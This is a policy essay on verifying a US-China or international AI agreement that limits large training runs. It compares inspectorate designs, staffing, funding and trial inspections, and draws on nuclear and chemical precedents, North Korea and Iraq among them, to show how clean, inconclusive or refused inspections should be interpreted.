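Outsiders would want proof that the allies were not protecting each other. The Soviet Union made this objection to Euratom in the 1960s, calling it self-inspection. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and takes some measurements of its own. An AI agreement could have a global body repeat a random share of the regional visits. Suppose the regional inspectors make 200 visits a year and cover up breaches on ten of them. Repeating 20 randomly chosen visits would give the global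 body a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 50 repeat visits.

### A joint secretariat that checks records

Daley's article in War on the Rocks describes a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China. Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, or reports based on them, and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. It would ask for managed access only when the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

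Similar ideas have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong wants AI systems to produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Parties other than the developers would also hold these records. Dong writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

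Of the five arrangements, the secretariat would expose the fewest secrets, because its staff would rarely enter a building. It also depends most on technology that is not yet available. The host can currently alter most of the records the secretariat would read, so until that changes, the secretariat would have to send people to check them.

Joint control could also let either government block inspections of its own sites. The agreement could avoid this by appointing one director from each country and letting each order, say, ten visits a year without the other's consent.

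Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much more ambitious agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research. A joint secretariat could start with those two countries and admit others as the coalition grew.

### A global agency

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out how to build an International AI Agency in five phases:

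1. National AI safety institutes test the most capable models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on common methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into international standards at summits.
4. The new agency checks whether companies publish what they promised, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. The agency holds trial audits and inspections of data centres.

The agency would also help countries use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues see such benefits as a way to persuade states to join. Belfield adds a stronger incentive, letting only states that follow the agency's rules import the most advanced chips. That would give smaller countries a good reason to admit inspectors, but would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or on China if it succeeds in making its own.

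Belfield points out that the IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A slow start is riskier in AI, where the technology could outgrow the rules several times in a decade. Writing in September 2024, he expected the first phase to take place in 2025. He also discusses an alternative, an organisation that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators. It would need fewer staff, but it could not tell whether a government was helping a company to cheat.

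Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model their proposed organisation on the OPCW, mainly because of how it involves industry. They argue against giving the IAEA the extra work.

### Asking a third country to verify

*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that Australia help verify an AI agreement. A country with leading AI laboratories might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to learn a rival's methods, and Australia has no such laboratories. It also has experience with arms control. In 1996, negotiations on the nuclear test-ban treaty required consensus, so a single state could block it. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

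The article concedes that China is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral. It proposes Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body, not as the sole verifier. Australia would also need to spend much more. Its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The entire annual budget would pay for roughly ten engineers at US$500,000 each.

Pairing Australia with a country that China trusts would resemble an arrangement that failed in Korea. The 1953 armistice set up a commission to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Korean side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed, each side accused the other of obstructing the inspection teams, and the teams withdrew in 1956. Third countries would be more useful hosting tests and supplying staff than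 acting as judges with equal votes.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table gives a judgement on each arrangement, based on its record or, for the secretariat and an AI agency, on proposals alone.

| Arrangement | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired national teams | Quick to set up | Weak, because each government learns what its team sees | High | High at home, low elsewhere |
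| Joint two-country agency | Fairly quick, but equal votes can cause deadlock | Slightly better, through common rules | High | High with both members if neither blocks findings |
| Regional body with a global one | Slow to build, quick to gain entry | Good among allies | Fairly high | Good if the global body repeats some checks |
| Joint technical secretariat | Waits on new technology, then could check records within days | Best, if the records leave out secrets | Needs a few very skilled analysts | Depends on trust in the recording devices |
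| Global agency | Slowest to build | Rivals learn less, but more nationalities have access | Hard to recruit | Highest with uninvolved governments |

A joint agency looks like the best choice for an agreement that begins with the United States and China. It could send national experts immediately, take over more of the checking as tamper-proof records become available, and hire staff from other countries as they join. The treaty should let each director order some visits on their own authority from the start, since neither government is likely to give up a veto later.

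### Finding and paying the inspectors

Suppose the example agreement covers 50 large sites, and ten inspectors spend five days at each site every month. That comes to 30,000 inspector-days in the field a year (50 × 12 × 10 × 5), about twice the IAEA's recent total. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 300 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

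They also warn that AI inspectors would be hard to recruit, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for either range. The lower one is plausible, since the IAEA uses the UN pay scale, on which a mid-level professional in Vienna earns around $100,000 or somewhat more, usually free of income tax. The higher range is harder to check because much of the pay comes as company shares, and it is also before tax. An engineer in California keeps about $300,000 of a $500,000 income, which reduces the smallest gap between the two groups from nearly four to one to a little over two to one, though the gap at the top of the range is still much larger.

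But most inspectors would not need to be senior AI engineers. They would count chips, check seals, calibrate power meters and compare records, which technicians and auditors can learn to do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The example agreement avoids this by setting a compute threshold, so inspectors only have to work out how much computing a site did. The inspectorate would still need some people who could recognise a training run disguised as ordinary use.

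If 60 of the 300 were senior engineers on $500,000 and the other 240 earned $130,000, salaries would come to $61 million a year. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. The salaries would equal about 0.009% of that. Governments could clearly afford them, but an organisation on the UN pay scale could not offer them, because the 60 engineers would earn more than its director. A new agency would therefore need its own pay scale.

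#### How long inspectors should stay

The OPCW limits most professional staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a loss of expertise, though they do not say how many good inspectors it has forced out. The rule also brings in people with recent experience and stops one country's nationals from holding a post for decades. Up-to-date skills matter more in AI than in chemistry, so negotiators should probably set different limits for different jobs.

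With a seven-year limit on service, an inspectorate of 300 has to replace at least 43 people a year. If each new inspector needs six months of training, training takes up about 7% of a full term. With two-year contracts, the inspectorate would have to replace 150 people a year, and training would take up a quarter of each contract. Technicians should therefore stay for many years, while senior engineers could come for two or three.

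An engineer on a short contract may go straight from inspecting one company's data centre to working for a competitor. The agency could pay departing engineers to stay out of the industry for a year. With 60 senior engineers on two-year contracts, about 30 would leave each year, and paying them would add $15 million to the annual budget.

Secondment, in which an employer lends staff and usually keeps paying them, would be cheaper, but it would recreate the divided loyalties that damaged the UN commission in Iraq. Universities and national AI institutes could still lend people to write procedures, test equipment and train inspectors. Seconded staff should not enter the sites of their employer's rivals.

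#### Who pays

If members paid according to the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States would owe 22% of the budget and China 20%. Either country could cut off about a fifth of the inspectorate's money if it came under suspicion. In a two-party agency that splits the cost equally, it could cut off half. To reduce this risk, members could pay two years in advance, or the agency could charge a fee for each covered chip. With 10 million declared chips and an assumed budget of $150 million, the fee would be $15 per chip per year, compared with about $30,000 to buy one. Governments could still order their companies not to pay, but the agency would not have to wait for parliaments to vote on its budget each year.

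### What governments and companies want

The US government has repeatedly rejected a global agency. At the summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September he told the UN Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices with each other, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

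These statements do not rule out a two-country agency, and the administration does not oppose all international verification. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. But no known US proposal would let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

China prefers to work through the UN and does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Its stated purposes were cooperation, common rules and wider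 access to AI. None of these positions commits China to accept inspectors.

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The United States had opposed UN-led governance of AI at a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. British and American government institutes already test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

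Company leaders have recently asked for more international cooperation on AI, but not for an inspectorate. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council in September 2026 that accountable governments must shape the most important decisions about AI, and that this would require international cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic more specifically called for common testing standards, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI's leaders had gone further in May 2023, when they proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits. Companies may support verification in general more readily than inspections of their own sites, so their reaction to a trial would be better evidence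 of their support than their speeches.

The American and Chinese positions overlap only a little. The two governments will talk to each other, but Washington rejects a global body and Beijing favours the UN. A small joint office is the most that could plausibly satisfy both soon, and even that may be too much. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former US official Chris McGuire said the September summit's results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the new incident channel to need some dedicated technical staff. If the two governments hired such staff, each would have a few engineers who already knew their counterparts.

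### Trial inspections before a treaty

Brazil and Argentina exchanged visits to nuclear sites before they set up their joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991. Brazil's president toured Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian one the next year. The visits verified very little, but they got both governments used to giving each other access.

The United States and China are informally discussing something similar for nuclear sites, but have not reached an agreement. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper citing CNN, the Chinese side first raised the idea with American officials in 2026, and the talks have covered visits to US national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. If the visits go ahead, the two governments could add a commercial data centre at little risk.

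The joint US-Chinese paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026 supports starting with research. In it, Shih and 11 colleagues examine how to turn goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They present no mechanism as ready for an agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

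Such work could begin at a commercial site in a third country, where neither side would have to reveal its own secrets. The Lowy Institute article suggests voluntary pilots in Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. New buildings could include monitoring equipment from the start. The article also cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other work, and a pilot could test this in a working facility. If the pilot went well, the United States and China could each open one commercial site that mainly answers customers' requests.

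In a trial, the organisers should break the rules on purpose on some visits, without telling the inspectors when or how. Touring only honest sites would show little about whether inspectors can detect cheating. The organisers might move 1,000 chips to another building, swap serial numbers, or log a small training run as inference. Other visits should contain no breach, so that the trial also measures false alarms.

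Convincing results require many test visits. If inspectors caught 18 of 20 planted breaches, their true success rate could be from about 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that they raise false alarms on fewer than one in 20 honest visits, they would need to complete 59 honest visits in a row without a false alarm. Most of the visits could take place on small clusters, where a test costs little.

The trial should also measure what inspectors learn by accident. The host could choose ten secrets, such as the start date of a new project or the name of a customer, and ask two groups of analysts to guess them. One group would have only public information, and the other would also have the inspectors' notes. If the first group got three right and the second got seven, the inspection probably revealed about four secrets. The host could then change the managed-access rules and repeat the test.

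Finally, the host should record what each visit costs. Opening 300 servers took ten hours in the earlier example. If a job on 29,000 chips had to stop throughout, the host would lose 290,000 chip-hours, worth $580,000 at an assumed $2 each. Monthly visits would then cost the site about $7 million a year, which would give negotiators good reason to fund methods that let inspectors check servers while a job is running.

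## Reading a clean, inconclusive or refused inspection

A trial like the one just described would measure how often inspectors catch a breach and how often they raise a false alarm. Governments need both rates to interpret a real report. A clean report is weak evidence of compliance if the inspectors usually miss breaches, and they miss more when the host has had several days to prepare.

### What remains at a data centre after a delay

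The times below are rough estimates for the example site with 100,000 chips. No known trial has measured how quickly an operator could clear such a site.

| Evidence | How quickly the host could remove or change it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored models | Seconds to minutes | Copies elsewhere, if any |
| Logs under the host's control | Minutes | Gaps, and anything inspectors already hold |
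| Network cables | One to two days | Cable trays |
| Chips | Hours for 5,000, many days for 100,000 | Empty racks and traces of truck traffic |
| Power and cooling equipment | Weeks or months | The grid connection |
| Electricity records | Quickly at the site, slowly everywhere else | Records at the grid operator and power stations |
| Staff testimony | Never fully, though the host can move or frighten people | Anyone willing to talk |

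The most informative evidence is the quickest to destroy. Deleting a drive's encryption key makes its contents unreadable within seconds, so a host could hide a finished model while the inspectors were still on their way. Logs are almost as easy to delete, but the host cannot alter or delete commitments or copies it has already sent to the inspectorate.

Cables are worth examining because they show what a site could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a layout in which groups of 128 chips have fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. They expect such a site to answer users' requests efficiently but to be of little use for large training runs. Inspectors who found this layout intact could be fairly confident that the site had not taken part in a large training run. But 50 technicians, each pulling out one cable a minute, could remove 100,000 cables in about 33 hours.

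The heavy equipment would still be there, since a large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes. Inspectors could tell from it how much power the site could use, but not what the chips had computed. Electricity records are more helpful, because a forbidden run uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A host could alter its own meter readings in an afternoon, but the change would be convincing only if the grid operator and the power stations altered theirs too, which a determined government could probably arrange.

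People remember what they worked on, but they may be afraid to talk. In early 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten accepted on the inspectors' terms (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, wanted to hold interviews abroad because he doubted that witnesses could speak freely inside Iraq.

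### How much each result should change a government's estimate

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has broken the agreement. It sends inspectors who catch 70% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. In 100 such cases, 20 states have broken the agreement and the inspectors miss six of them. They also give clean reports to all 80 compliant states. The chance of a breach after a clean report is therefore

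6 ÷ (6 + 80) = 7%.

The same method works for a refusal. If 60% of violators and 10% of compliant states refuse entry, then 12 of the 20 violators and 8 of the 80 compliant states refuse. The chance that a refusing state has broken the agreement is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

| Result | Share of violators with this result | Share of compliant states with it | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
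| Clean report | 30% | 100% | 7% |
| Clean report from inspectors who arrive late and catch only 30% of breaches | 70% | 100% | 15% |
| Inconclusive report | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Refusal | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Refusal, if compliant states refuse more often | 60% | 30% | 33% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. If compliant states refused 30% of the time instead of 10%, most refusals would come from compliant states. States may also refuse for several reasons at once, as Iran may be doing with the IAEA. An inconclusive report is evidence of a breach only if violators cause such reports more often than compliant states do. If missing footage and odd meter readings are as common at compliant sites as at violators' sites, the estimated probability of a breach should stay at 20%.

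A clean report also covers only the places that inspectors visited. Suppose the original 20% chance of a breach was split evenly between the declared site and an undeclared site. A clean report on the declared site would then lower the total only to 14%.

A second clean visit would lower the 7% to about 2% if missing a breach on the first visit did not change the inspectors' chance of missing it on the second. The figure would barely fall if the host had fooled the inspectors with doctored logs the first time and could do so again.

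### North Korea in 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until April 1992. The next month it declared a small quantity of plutonium, less than 100 grams according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). North Korea claimed to have separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

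IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the operation, and by July the results contradicted the declaration. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium to waste it had not shown the inspectors. Blix, who then led the IAEA, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The samples suggested that there had been several operations, but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

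American satellite images suggested where the missing waste might be. Inspectors had visited what looked like a one-storey building, but earlier images showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Workers had covered another likely waste store with earth and planted trees on it. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An AI project also has both small and bulky evidence, but laboratories can learn far more from nuclear waste than from an electrical transformer.

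On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's information. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had denied inspectors access (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

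The refusal was damaging because it followed contradictory measurements. If those measurements had already raised a government's estimated probability of a breach to 80%, the refusal would raise it to 96%, using the example's original refusal rates.

North Korea later destroyed some of the best remaining evidence. The IAEA wanted to set aside fuel rods from the reactor so it could reconstruct the reactor's history. In May 1994 Blix warned that the opportunity would be lost "within days", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). North Korea unloaded the fuel in such a disorderly way that, in Fischer's account, reconstruction became virtually impossible.

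That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the North's nuclear programme, but inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspected sites. Fischer concludes that Washington decided to accept uncertainty about past plutonium production in order to stop further production. Governments might accept a similar deal over AI, but it would be worse if a single hidden training run had already produced the model they feared.

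### Iraq in 2002–03

UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, let them enter any site immediately, stop all movement around it and interview people in private (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Iraq accepted these terms under threat of war, so its acceptance is a poor guide to what the United States or China would accept.

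By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to the United Nations (2003). Inspectors found a few empty chemical munitions, and missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, which Iraq began to destroy. They found no hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but Iraq could not account for everything it had made. Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* cites a document suggesting that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. He warned against concluding that the material existed, but could not rule it out.

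The nuclear findings were clearer. According to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA had inspected 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. The agency had also concluded that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic.

On 7 March the Security Council heard both sets of findings and remained divided. US Secretary of State Colin Powell said Iraq must not shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. He also recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from wrongly concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The French, German and Russian foreign ministers argued that the inspections were making progress and should continue.

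Governments can disagree like this even if they accept the same facts. Suppose one government thinks there is a 90% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and another thinks the chance is 30%. Both think that if the weapons exist, inspectors have a 70% chance of finding them. After a clean report, the first government's estimate falls to 73% and the second's to 11%. The governments on the council also disagreed about whether war was an acceptable response, which inspectors could not settle.

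Blix told the UN Security Council that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day (Blix 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found a small number of old chemical munitions. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search, told senators that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

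Iraqi officials told the Iraq Survey Group that an IAEA inspection in June 1991 had prompted Iraq to destroy its hidden weapons. Because Iraq destroyed them without inspectors present, it could not prove 12 years later that they were gone. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure what Iraq had poured into the ground so long before. Similarly, a state that secretly trained a forbidden model and then deleted it could not prove that no copy survived.

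Iraq also had a motive to look guilty. Saddam Hussein wanted others to think he had more weapons capability than he did, according to PBS (2004), citing Duelfer. Duelfer considered Iraq's decision to admit inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. With the example's original figures, a state's decision to admit inspectors would lower the chance of a breach from 20% to 10% before they inspected anything. But Iraq was under threat of invasion, which might have persuaded a guilty state to admit inspectors too.

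### Facts, verdicts and responses

Inspectors can establish that a state had 5,000 undeclared chips or that it locked a door. Someone then has to decide whether that broke the agreement, and governments have to choose a response. The table shows who does each of these three tasks under the IAEA and the OPCW, and who did them in Iraq.

| | Reports the facts | Decides whether there was a breach | Responds |
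|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, through the director general | Board of 35 states | The board can cut off the agency's aid; the Security Council can impose sanctions |
| OPCW | Inspectors, through the director-general | Executive Council of 41 states, or the conference of all members | The conference can suspend a member's rights; grave cases can go to the UN |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | The Security Council, though the United States claimed a right to act alone | The United States and its allies, by invading |

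The IAEA's board usually decides by a simple majority of those voting, while the OPCW's council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, for a decision of substance. This makes it hard to declare a breach of the chemical convention, even though a challenge inspection is easy to start. The OPCW's conference did punish Syria in 2021 over the use of chemical weapons, but the penalty was mild. It suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which embarrassed the country.

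Inspectors' reports can come close to a verdict. Before the board voted on North Korea, Blix told its members that the country was in non-compliance. Ten years later he was more careful about Iraq. Asked whether Iraq had cooperated "immediately, unconditionally and actively", he said the answer could be seen in the facts he had reported. He then addressed each word without declaring a breach. He said Iraq had tried to attach conditions but had not persisted in them. Its recent steps could be seen as "active" or even "proactive", but they were not "immediate", because they came three or four months after the resolution.

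Resolution 1441 made the dispute over Iraq worse because governments disagreed about who could act on a breach. It defined in advance false declarations and a failure to cooperate as a further breach, which the Security Council would then assess. France said the final text had removed any automatic use of force. The United States said nothing in it prevented a country from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

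After the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, the council called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. Fischer thought the council's reluctance to act was perhaps more serious than the failure to gain access. An AI agreement would face a bigger obstacle, because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution against themselves. The agreement would therefore need penalties of its own that no accused state could block.

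### A sequence for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could set a deadline for each step, from the first question to the penalty. The illustrative deadlines below combine the 48 hours the test-ban treaty allows for an explanation with the 24 hours the draft *Article X* allows for access. That draft lets its council request more information before an inspection but sets no deadline for the answer.

| Step | Deadline | Share of a forbidden run that 100,000 chips could do by then |
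|---|---|---|
| The host explains the concern and preserves all records | Day 2 | 7% |
| Inspectors enter | Day 3 | 10% |
| Inspectors return to examine anything unresolved | Day 7 | 24% |
| Inspectors issue a factual finding | Day 9 | 31% |
| The parties decide whether there was a breach | Day 11 | 38% |
| Agreed penalties take effect | Day 12 | 41% |

Deadlines matter because a host can use talks to delay. After the board's finding in April 1993, the IAEA and North Korea exchanged messages for months. At talks in September, North Korea refused to discuss the disputed sites and demanded an apology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

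Even a 12-day process would often be too slow. If suspicion arose at a random point in the example site's 29-day run, the process would finish before the run 59% of the time. The process would nearly always finish first at a site with 10,000 chips, but a site with a million chips could complete the same run in 69 hours, before inspectors entered on day three. In 1993, 51 days passed between the IAEA's formal request and its board's finding, and the Security Council took another 40 to respond. The example site could have completed three runs in those 91 days.

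The agreement would therefore need a way to stop the run while the process continued. It could require the host to pause the disputed chips as soon as the host received the request, or to use them only for jobs that inspectors could check. Pausing 100,000 chips for 12 days would cost about $58 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a host that turned out to be innocent should probably receive compensation. At declared sites, equipment installed in advance could instead slow the links between groups of chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's layout, so that the site could keep serving users but not train efficiently. At an undeclared site, other governments could check that the host had paused by looking for a drop in the heat from the cooling equipment.

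Refusing entry, or refusing to pause, should count as a breach in itself. The board treated North Korea's refusal this way, so it did not have to prove how much plutonium was hidden. But on the example's original figures, four in ten refusals come from compliant states, so the first penalty should be easy to reverse, such as a halt to chip deliveries that ends when inspectors get in. Heavier penalties could follow if inspectors find a forbidden run, or if the refusal continues past a fixed date.

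If the run finishes first, ordering the state to delete the model would not solve the problem, since nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. The example agreement allows large runs that states declare, so a more practical remedy would be to require the state to declare the model, let the other parties test it, and accept monitoring of the data centres that run it.
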